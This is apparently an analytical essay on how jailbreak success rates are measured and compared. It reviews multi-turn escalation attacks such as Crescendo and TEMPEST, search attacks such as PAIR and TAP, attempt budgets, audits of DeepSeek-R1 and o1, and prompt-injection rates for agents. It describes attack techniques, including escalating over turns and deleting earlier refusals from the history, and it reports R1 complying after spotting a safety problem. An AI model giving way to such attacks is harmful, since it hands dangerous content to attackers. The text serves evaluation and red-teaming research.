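An experiment by Russinovich and colleagues suggests how much the second ability could matter. They measured how likely Llama-2 70B was to agree to a mild task, writing a paragraph with a swear word in it, at the end of a three-message conversation. The probability was 99.9% when the last message only referred back to what the model had already written, and below 1% when the last message named the word. Llama-2 had no chain of thought. A reasoning model that spelled out the last request would have in its context the version that Llama-2 almost always refused.

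The same experiment shows how a model's earlier answers can make it more likely to agree to later requests. When the researchers left out the first message, which was harmless, the probability that the model would agree to the last one fell from 99.9% to 17.3%. They also removed the most influential sentence from the model's previous answer, and the probability still rose to about 100% as the model read the rest. No single sentence was responsible, so a check that looks for one bad sentence would have missed the problem. The experiment covered only one short conversation with one model from 2023, and agreement here means only that the reply was likely to begin with "Sure" rather than "I". But reasoning models also build on their own text, and there is no obvious reason why a chain of thought would prevent the same effect.

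Multi-turn attacks also make it hard for a model to find a harmful step to reason about. *MultiBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, compared single prompts with conversations that had the same harmful goals. It found that prompts that looked benign on their own became effective in sequence, and that success rose with the number of turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B hardened with "circuit breakers", a form of training meant to interrupt harmful output from inside the model. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, whereas earlier work had found that this defense cut the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. The hardened model does not reason, but the result shows that strong protection against single messages may not extend to conversations.

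Deleting refusals from the conversation makes the attack even harder for the model to detect. Three earlier refusals would be a good reason to treat the fourth message with suspicion, but after deletion the history contains only a friendly exchange in which the model cooperated. Whether a real attacker can delete refusals depends on the product. Russinovich and colleagues edited their messages where the chat service allowed it and otherwise started a new conversation.

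In automated search, a reasoning model has even less evidence of an attack, because it has only the wording of the current prompt to judge. If the attacker model has found a version that seems legitimate, more reasoning may not reveal the problem. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, extra reasoning gave no clear protection against freely reworded requests.

### TAP prompts against three pairs of models

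Krishna and colleagues used garak to test reasoning models and similar models without reasoning. The one TAP probe they included produced the widest gap between the two groups of any attack category in the study.

| Pair (without reasoning / with reasoning) | TAP success rate without reasoning | TAP success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B / QwQ-32B | 40.7% | 81.5% |
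| Llama-3.3-70B / Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | 48.1% | 25.9% |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that TAP may have exploited the chain of thought to get past defenses that held in the other models. But the test probably involved no search. According to garak's current documentation, the TAP probe that runs by default replays prewritten prompts, and the live versions of TAP and PAIR are switched off. All six rates are multiples of 1/27, which would fit nine stored prompts sent three times each. If so, the probe measured how well a fixed set of prompts developed against some other model transferred to the models tested. The 81.5% is then not comparable with results from live searches, such as those testers have run on o1-preview. A live search against V3 might also do far better than 3.7%.

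The gap between R1 and V3, 22 successes against 1, is still too large to be due to chance. As with the suffix probe, automatic scoring and differences in safety training could each explain part of it.

Nemotron is the counterexample, as it was for suffixes. It is a reasoning model, but the stored prompts worked on it about half as often as on Llama. Krishna and colleagues' averages (63.0% with reasoning, 30.8% without) don't show this difference, and one probe on three mismatched pairs can't establish which result is typical.

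### The TEMPEST replication

TEMPEST combines escalation with search. It opens several conversations about the same request, changes its approach when the target resists, and abandons those that are going badly. The original 2025 study reported success rates of 97% to 100% on three chat models. In December 2025, *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) repeated the attack on ten newer models, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Each request started with up to six conversations of up to five turns. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and was the main judge. An attack counted as successful only if the reply received the maximum harm score of 10.

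In the table, the third column is Young's average number of turns, and the last divides the messages sent to each model by 100.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average turns | Messages sent per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Gemma3 12B | 100% | 1.1 | 3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2.0 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 1.6 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1.6 | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3.6 | 33 |
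| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 9.8 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 11.4 | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 22.7 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 17.2 | 28 |

TEMPEST succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests against six models, mostly without much escalation. Every success against Mistral Large 3 came with the first message. Kimi K2 typically complied after one or two turns, although TEMPEST sent it 13 messages per request across all conversations. Against these models, the attack worked mainly by searching for a good opening. The average turn counts for the more resistant models exceed the limit of five per conversation, so they presumably add up several conversations. They also appear to include requests on which the attack failed.

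TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture and size. Young treats this as a controlled test of reasoning and recommends thinking mode as a safety measure. However, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model, and its additional training may have changed how it handles harmful requests, so reasoning alone may not explain the 55-point drop.

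TEMPEST also sent Kimi K2 Thinking fewer messages per request (28) than it sent each GPT-OSS model (about 80). It stops when an attack succeeds and drops conversations with low scores, so it may have ended its attempts on Kimi K2 Thinking sooner. The 42% success rate against Kimi K2 Thinking might have been higher if it had received as many messages as the GPT-OSS models.

Results for the other reasoning models were mixed. Both GPT-OSS models were among the four that resisted best, but TEMPEST succeeded 96% of the time against Cogito 2.1, which Young classifies as a reasoning model. Size made no consistent difference either, since TEMPEST succeeded on every request against both the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral.

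DeepSeek V3.1 was both attacker and judge, which could inflate the rates, and it was also one of the ten targets. Young rechecked 500 conversations with a second model, Llama Guard 3, and the two models' labels matched on 78.8% of them. DeepSeek labeled 74 conversations harmful that Llama Guard labeled safe, while Llama Guard labeled 32 harmful that DeepSeek labeled safe. The published rates are therefore probably somewhat high, but a bias of this size can't explain the gap between the two Kimi models.

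Young did not test o1, o3, R1 or any Claude model. The study shows that a 2025 attack still worked on most open models current in December 2025, and that at least one reasoning model was far harder to attack than a closely related model.

### How much of the success comes from search

Limiting the number of messages is one way to separate search from escalation. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. They first used each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with no restarts after a failure. The table gives the results for GPT-5, a reasoning model.

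| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

Success rates fell by between 20 and 35 percentage points for the three attacks that can backtrack repeatedly or start over with a new plan, so much of their success came from search. Crescendo's success rate didn't fall, which suggests that it either works on GPT-5 within a few steps or doesn't work at all.

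The rows are not comparable because each attack had its own standard for success. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues required three judges to agree and kept the limit of ten exchanges, no attack succeeded on more than 25.2% of requests to GPT-5, and Foot-in-the-Door fell to 7.6%. Under the same conditions, Crescendo worked on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o and 18.3% to GPT-5. GPT-5 resisted escalation better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI had changed much more than the reasoning, including adding safety classifiers.

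Zhang, Wei and colleagues then ran Crescendo on 21 models with one judge and a controlled budget. Ten of the models had reasoning enabled.

| Model | Reasoning enabled | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | yes | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 30.8% | 3.1% |
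| GPT-5 | yes | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | no | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 21.4% | 0.6% |

Across the 21 models, Crescendo succeeded on an average of 48% of requests to models with reasoning and 62% to those without. But the success rates of the two groups overlap heavily, and the groups contain models from different developers. The lowest rate among the 21 was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had reasoning off, while Crescendo succeeded on nearly three quarters of requests to Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on.

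A model's measured attack success rate can also vary tenfold with the choice of attack. X-Teaming, which plans a whole strategy in advance, almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Crescendo worked on nearly a third of requests. An auditor who used only X-Teaming would conclude that the model resists almost all multi-turn jailbreaks.

### Cisco's comparison of single messages and conversations

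*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The testers sent each configuration 2,006 single-turn prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all 15, adapting their messages as they went. The table lists nine of the 15. Its single-turn rates for the Nova models are the multi-turn rates minus the reported gap between the two tests.

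| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other four Claude models had multi-turn rates between 13.0% and 16.2%, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had rates just above 12%. All five Claude models had rates below 4% on single messages.

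The models ranked differently in conversations than on single messages. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single messages but the lowest in conversations. At least five models did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on single messages, but only Grok without reasoning did worse in conversations. Single-message attacks succeeded only slightly more often against GPT-5.4 than against Claude Opus 4.5, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often. GPT-5.4 also did worse in conversations than its smaller versions.

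Conversation may not account for all of each model's gap, because the two tests differ in other ways. They appear to use different requests, since Conley and Chang sort the single-turn prompts by types such as hate speech and profanity, and the conversations by categories such as murder and prompt extraction. The multi-turn rate also counts attacks rather than requests or conversations. There were almost five attacks per conversation, so a conversation in which only one worked adds one success and several failures. These differences could explain the Nova results better than longer conversations making those models safer.

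Grok 4.1 Fast is a better test of reasoning because the requests, the counting method and, according to Cisco, the model were the same with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate by about half, from 88.3% to 43.5%, and the single-turn rate by less than a third. We would expect this pattern if reasoning helps a model detect where a conversation is heading, but it could also appear if xAI had concentrated its safety training on the reasoning setting. Even with reasoning on, Grok was the third-easiest of the 15 models to attack in conversation. The result may not apply to models that already refuse well without reasoning.

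In Cisco's report, Conley and Chang divide multi-turn attacks into five main strategies. Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest average success rate, at 20.0%, and role-play over several turns had the highest, at 29.9%. The differences between models were far larger. For every strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but *MT-JailBench* found rates broadly similar to Cisco's for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok with reasoning on, using different requests and a different judge. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less consistent, at 13.0% in Cisco's test and either 3.1% or 30.8% in *MT-JailBench*, depending on the attack. By December 2026, newer releases had replaced most of the 15 models as their developers' best, and neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2, the GPT-6 series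 or Gemini 4.

### Changing an answer under pressure

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) measured whether nine reasoning models abandon correct answers to factual questions when challenged. They used 700 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and mathematics. After each correct answer, they sent eight challenges in random order, such as expressing doubt, claiming expertise or suggesting a wrong answer. Despite the word "attacks" in the title, the study is not evidence about jailbreaks, because no question asked for anything harmful.

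Eight of the nine models held to their answers significantly better than GPT-4o, on a score that penalizes early mistakes most. "Claude 4.5" was the exception, and DeepSeek-R1's advantage was barely significant. Claude changed its answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 260 of 643 for R1 and 30 of 621 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Resisting pressure to change its answer could help a model keep refusing when a user argues with it. It should help less against escalation, where the attacker never asks the model to reverse itself. Each message asks for a little more of what the model has already agreed to provide, so a strong tendency to stay consistent could even help the attacker.

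The jailbreak results support treating resistance to jailbreaks and steadiness on factual questions as separate abilities. The Claude 4.5 models were among the hardest to attack in Cisco's conversations, with attack success rates of 11% to 14%, even though Claude 4.5 was the least steady model on factual questions. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the steadiest, yet TEMPEST got harmful answers from it on 73 of 100 requests. The test methods also differed. Li, Krishnan and Padman used the same eight kinds of challenge for every model and did not adapt them to the replies, while TEMPEST and Crescendo change their approach whenever the target resists.

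## How many attempts an audit allows

Search methods such as PAIR and TAP keep trying until a jailbreak works or the attempts run out. The number of attempts an audit allows for each harmful request therefore directly affects its attack success rate. The audits of R1 and o1 differ widely in this respect. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used a program to search for a jailbreak for each request, whereas DeepSeek used templates written in advance in *DeepSeek-R1*. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta and Ugarte, 2025) used unsafe requests generated by a testing tool. In February 2025, members of the Cisco and Pennsylvania group also published a companion paper with a higher attack success rate for o1-preview.

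| Audit | Reported rate | Size of test | Attempts per request | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Pennsylvania, January 2025 | R1 100%; o1-preview 26% | 50 requests | not published | automated search |
| Companion paper, February 2025 | o1-preview 56% | probably 50 requests | more than one | automated search |
| Holistic AI, February 2025 | R1 68%; o1 0% | 37 prompts | no retries | fixed jailbreak prompts |
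| Protect AI, 2025 | R1 65% | more than 400 prompts | no retries | fixed library of mixed attacks |
| Krishna and colleagues, 2025 | R1 26% (DAN), 82% (TAP) | 35 groups of prompts | three, averaged | fixed prompts |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 | R1 without filters 86% | 2,232 templates | no retries | fixed templates |
| Arrieta and Ugarte, 2025 | R1's 70B version 12% | 1,260 requests | no retries | generated unsafe requests |

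The lowest R1 figure, 12%, is for a distilled model and comes from a test in which nobody searched for jailbreaks. OpenAI's o3-mini gave unsafe responses to 1.2% of the same inputs.

An extra prompt can raise or lower the success rate when an audit reports the share of prompts that worked. If the audit instead reports the share of requests for which any attempt worked, as searches usually do, an extra attempt can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Repeating a prompt doesn't necessarily have this effect. Krishna and colleagues sent each prompt three times but averaged the results, so one success in three attempts counted as a third of a success.

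### The 100% result for R1

Cisco's team, which came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company Cisco had acquired in 2024, published the audit on January 31, 2025. The researchers ran an automatic jailbreaking program on six models, using 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench's 400 text behaviors. They detected refusals automatically and had people check the successful jailbreaks. According to Cisco, the audit cost less than $50.

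The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests to R1. Cisco published the attack success rates for the other models in a chart, and news outlets reported the figures. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* gives 96% for Llama 3.1 and 26% for o1-preview. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude, and CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* gives 86% for GPT-4o.

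| Model | Reasoning model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | no | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | yes | 26% | 13 |

The reasoning models had the best and worst results. R1 did worst, but only two requests separated it from Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, and that gap is too small to rank the two. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The audit could not test this explanation because it compared finished models from different developers.

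The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0. At that setting the model picks the most probable word each time, so it should give nearly the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. This makes a successful jailbreak easier to reproduce. The program could still make more than one attempt, because a search changes the prompt between tries.

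Cisco did not publish the attempt budget, and the cost limits it only loosely. If the $50 covered all six models, the program ran 300 searches at an average of less than 17 cents each. But the models differed in price and reply length, so nobody can convert that average into a number of attempts. R1 may also have complied with most requests on the first try while o1-preview refused dozens of times, and a success rate alone would not show that difference.

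Some coverage misreported the audit. The researchers used 50 harmful requests, and their program had to find a jailbreak for each. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, told Fortune's readers that they had used 50 common jailbreak prompts. That would make the audit a fixed-prompt test like Holistic AI's, and 100% would mean that all 50 well-known jailbreaks had worked. The attack succeeded on 86% of harmful prompts with GPT-4o and 64% with Gemini, but *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives these figures as the shares the models blocked.

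### 26% or 56% for o1-preview

The companion paper appeared on February 3, three days after the audit. It reported a 56% attack success rate for o1-preview, more than twice Cisco's figure, along with results for older methods against the same model. In one-shot transfer, the tester develops a prompt on another model and sends it to the target once.

| Attack on o1-preview | Attack success rate | Equivalent out of 50 |
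|---|---|---|
| One-shot transfer | 10–14% | 5–7 |
| PAIR | 16% | 8 |
| TAP | 20% | 10 |
| Cisco's January audit | 26% | 13 |
| Companion paper's main method | 56% | 28 |

All these rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if the paper also used 50 requests. If it did, Cisco's 26% is too close to the PAIR and TAP results to show that its program did better than either. However, a gap as large as the one between 26% and 56% would occur less than 1% of the time in two independent samples of 50 if the true rates were equal.

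One firm conclusion from the comparison is that the attack matters as much as the model. Within a single paper, the attack success rate on o1-preview ranged from 10% to 56%, depending on the attack. PAIR and TAP, the search methods from 2023, still worked on o1-preview in early 2025, but on no more than a fifth of the requests. TAP had worked on 90% of requests to GPT-4 in its original test, though that test used different requests.

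It is unclear why the same group published both 26% and 56%. The later test may have allowed more attempts, used a better version of the search, drawn different requests from HarmBench, or applied a different standard for success. Cisco wrote that its method went beyond its earlier work on TAP and promised a follow-up with details, but it did not give the settings needed to tell which of these explanations apply.

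The gap between R1's and o1-preview's attack success rates depends on how many attempts an audit allows. In Cisco's audit, the gap was 74 percentage points, and R1's rate was already 100%. If an attack at least as strong on both models reached 56% on o1-preview, the gap would shrink to 44 points because R1's rate could not rise. An even stronger attack would narrow the gap further, even though neither model had changed.

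### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. Then the probability that all *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so:

P(at least one success in *K* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* were 2% for every request, 15 tries would produce a success rate of 26% and 41 tries would produce 56%, even with the same model, requests and strength of each attempt. These values were chosen to match the two results for o1-preview. They illustrate how much the number of tries can matter, but they do not explain Cisco's figures, since neither *p* nor *K* is known.

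A model may refuse some requests however many times an attacker tries, yet comply easily with others. The next table compares two hypothetical models that both fail on 2% of single attempts. The first fails 2% of the time on every request. The second never fails on half of the requests and fails 4% of the time on the rest.

| Attempts per request | 2% on every request | 4% on half, 0% on half |
|---|---|---|
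| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 15 | 26% | 23% |
| 41 | 56% | 41% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |

An audit with one attempt per request could not distinguish these models, and an audit with 15 barely could. With 100 attempts, the difference is obvious. The second model's attack success rate cannot exceed 50%, because the model always refuses the same half of the requests.

Real results look more like the second column. *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (2024) tested a new attack on four older chat models, with 50 different prompts for each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviors. Success rose quickly at first, but the gains shrank after about 20 attempts, and the rates for GPT-4 and Llama-2 leveled off at roughly 45%. If every request had been equally vulnerable and 20 attempts had succeeded on 45% of them, 50 attempts would have succeeded on about 78%. The remaining requests were evidently much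 harder for that attack, so further attempts with it would have succeeded on few of them.

A different attack might still have broken them. In Young's test of ten open models, where the attacker could change its approach, 79 of the 100 requests succeeded against at least eight models and only 3 succeeded against five or fewer. Every request succeeded against at least one model. A plateau can therefore reflect the limits of one attack as well as the strength of a model's refusals, so a tester should try another method before concluding that the model is safe on those requests.

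Attempts are not independent either. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later tries should be better. An attacker who sends minor variations of the same idea gets less from each try than the formula predicts.

### Rates that measure different things

Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of success rates are invalid whatever the sample size, because the rates estimate different quantities. They compare the problem to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for patients on the standard treatment and two-year survival for patients on a new drug. A larger trial would make both figures more precise but would not make them comparable.

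In their account, a tester has to specify four things to define what a success rate measures:

- the harmful requests of interest
- what counts as success
- what the attacker knows and can do
- how results from separate attempts combine into one result per request

The number of attempts an audit allows can affect the attack success rate it reports. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because in most studies it gives the share of the attacker's goals that were met at least once, not the share of attacks that worked.

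Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method worked on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B and GCG on only 31%. Huang's method varied the settings that control how a model picks its words, collected 392 responses to each request, and used a scoring model to select the most promising one. GCG improved a suffix over 500 steps but then got only one response to it. By the formula, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would produce at least one success in 392 responses about 98% of the time. The comparison may therefore reveal little about which method is better. A fairer one would have tested 392 of the suffixes that GCG produced along the way.

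Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that study on Llama 2 to see how the settings affected the results. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. The added randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which was often enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

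In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreaks. They took 160 requests from an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. That evaluation gave each jailbreak about 50 tries but the plain requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the plain requests had succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues' best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

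Repeating a request was thus about as effective as the best jailbreak, and apparently more effective than most. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges. Some of the requests were also quite harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering those is hardly a safety failure. Even so, a study that tries a jailbreak 50 times should also try the plain request 50 times, because otherwise there is no way to tell how much the jailbreak added.

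Llama 2 is a 2023 model that does not reason, and the 83% depended on a very high temperature. Cisco used a temperature of 0, which would have made repeating the same prompt nearly useless, so R1's 100% cannot have come from resampling, though it could have come from trying many different prompts. Cisco's 100% and Holistic AI's 68% could both be accurate, because Cisco estimated how often a search eventually finds a jailbreak for R1, while Holistic AI estimated how often a particular collection of prompts works.

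These differences are hard to correct afterwards because a reader can recalculate a success rate for a different number of attempts only if the tester kept the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. They ran their own experiments because existing records were not detailed enough.

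Two reports from the same company can also differ because they count different things. In January 2025, Cisco counted the requests for which it found a jailbreak, whereas Conley and Chang's multi-turn rates from 2026 count individual attacks, several to a conversation. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.7% could mean that attacks succeeded in only a quarter of conversations, if the successes were clustered, or in nearly all of them, if most conversations had just one success. It therefore can't be compared with R1's 100%.

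### Counting effort instead of success

Enough attempts can push the attack success rate to 100% on almost every model, and the rate then no longer distinguishes one model from another. The vulnerability database of Promptfoo, a company that sells AI testing tools, lists an automated attack that reached 100% on 37 of the 41 models tested, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to o1. VentureBeat reports a similar outcome from a public challenge by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, an average of about 82,000 per model, and broke all of them. With that many attacks, a model would almost certainly fail at least once even if only one in 10,000 worked.

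Testers can avoid this ceiling by reporting how much effort a success takes. OpenAI did so when its red-teamers attacked o1-preview at different levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, which means about 9% and 4% of attempts succeeded. A test that recorded only whether the red-teamers ever succeeded would have shown a 100% attack success rate at both levels.

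JailbreakBench's public leaderboard lists the average number of queries next to each success rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduces an entry in which PAIR scored 0% against Llama-2 7B protected by a filter, with 2,205 queries listed. That 0% is far more convincing than one based on a single attempt.

A query count depends on which queries are included. Young reports more than 97,000 queries for 1,000 combinations of model and request, or about 97 for each. But the models under attack received only about 31 messages per request on average. Most of the other queries presumably went to the model that wrote the attacks and judged the replies. An operator deciding how many messages to allow before blocking an account needs the lower figure. The higher figure is useful for estimating the attacker's bill.

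### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

A fixed prompt set is cheap to run and gives every model the same test, which other people can repeat. Its results don't depend on how skillful the attacker was that day. This makes it useful for comparing two versions of a model or checking whether a developer has dealt with a known jailbreak.

Tests that use known prompts are weak because developers can train against those prompts. In October 2025, researchers including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind re-examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to each defense raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The original tests had relied largely on fixed attacks, which measure resistance to older methods. OpenAI's near-perfect scores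 for o3 and Holistic AI's zero for o1 also come from fixed attacks, so neither rules out a high success rate for an attacker who keeps searching for a prompt that works.

The choice between fixed and adaptive tests can also change a model's rank. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used WildGuard, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and found that R1 had the lowest attack success rate of the open models it covered. Cisco's adaptive search ranked R1 last, behind the open model Llama 3.1. The two studies compared different groups of models, so this isn't a strict reversal. All the models did poorly on the WildGuard prompts, including o3-mini. R1 sometimes recognized while reasoning that a request posed a safety problem, then carried it out anyway.

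A fixed set of prompts can approximate a larger attempt budget if the tester counts a request as a success when any of its prompts works. In Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues' cipher test, no single cipher worked against o4-mini on more than 28% of requests, but at least one of the nine worked on 81%. An attacker needs no skill to try all nine in turn, so the higher figure is closer to the success rate of someone willing to spend a few minutes.

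Sometimes a single old prompt is enough. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organization FAR.AI, using requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The model refused every request they asked plainly. They then tried an unaltered jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on 100% of the requests.

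Struppek and colleagues estimate that this attack takes about 15 minutes of a person's time. Two other attacks, which they estimate take 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these success rates were not inflated, as some are, by answers that comply but contain nothing useful. FAR.AI's post does not give the number of requests or the number of tries at each, but more tries could hardly raise rates this high.

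An audit that used only plain requests would have given V4-Pro a perfect score in May 2026, so a perfect direct-request score does not rule out a working jailbreak. The result also weakens the idea that old jailbreaks stop working on their own as models improve. The prompt resembles the role-play templates of 2023, and it still worked on a more capable model because DeepSeek had apparently not trained against it. Since V4-Pro's weights are public, DeepSeek cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

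In FAR.AI's test, one prompt transferred between two closely related models, and V4-Pro's developer has a poor record in other audits, so the result does not suggest that the same prompt would work on Claude or GPT models. A fixed set of prompts that included this one would have detected the problem at once, which is a good reason to keep such sets up to date and run them before any search.

### Single-attempt and many-attempt figures from the labs

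VentureBeat compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from the second half of 2025. Anthropic included results from automated campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to single jailbreak attempts. For o1, the article gives single-attempt success rates of 6% for harmful text and 5% for malicious code.

OpenAI's 6% and Cisco's 26% could therefore both describe o1 fairly well, although the versions and requests also differed. A single-attempt rate is a reasonable guide to how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer from a copied jailbreak, but a poor guide to what someone can get with many attempts. OpenAI's goodness@0.1 score for o1 is closer to a test with several tries, because it includes only the jailbreaks that work best on each request.

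The many-attempt figures that VentureBeat quotes for Claude are for prompt injection. They measure whether an AI agent obeys instructions that a third party has planted in its reading material, and a model could do well on that and badly on jailbreaks. They are still the clearest published example of how a rate grows with the budget. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the tests, found these rates for Opus 4.5:

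| Attempts | Prompt-injection success rate | Rate if all targets were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate. The result is close to the measured rate at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, where it makes Opus 4.5 look almost defenseless. Some of the targets must therefore have been much harder than others.

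The article also gives one figure each for Gemini 3 Pro (12.5%) and GPT-5.1 (21.9%) on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, next to the 4.7% for Opus 4.5. Presumably all three are for one attempt. Comparing GPT-5.1's 21.9% with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 at 10 attempts would wrongly make Opus 4.5 look more vulnerable than GPT-5.1.

VentureBeat's summary table can be misread in a similar way. It lists attack success rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt and 0% after 200, which makes repeated attacks look less effective. The 0% comes from a separate test, in which the model operated a computer with extended thinking on. The attack success rate for the earlier Sonnet 4.5 reached 85.7% in computer use, so 0% is a notable improvement in that setting. But the test used planted instructions, so it does not show how Opus 4.5 would respond to 200 jailbreak attempts.

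## Which version of the system was tested

Two auditors can send the same prompts to "DeepSeek-R1", allow the same number of attempts, and still test different systems. One might download the weights and send prompts directly to the model, while the other might use DeepSeek's chat service, where filters can withdraw a reply. "R1" can also mean one of the smaller distilled models, or R1-0528, the update DeepSeek released in May 2025. With Claude and many newer models, the auditor also chooses whether reasoning is on. Any of these choices can change the attack success rate. In DeepSeek's own test, filters alone lowered the rate from 86% to 4%.

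### DeepSeek's results with and without its filters

DeepSeek published its safety results for R1 in September 2025 with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper (covered in Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study*, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added safety details in response to peer reviewers' comments. By then, outside auditors had been publishing jailbreak rates for R1 for more than seven months.

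DeepSeek's official service runs R1 behind a moderation layer, a set of filters outside the model that the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, a program checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the reply to DeepSeek-V3, together with 11 written safety standards. The service can retract the exchange if V3 finds a violation. Besides dangerous instructions, the standards rule out profanity, predictions of lottery numbers, and false promises to send an email for the user.

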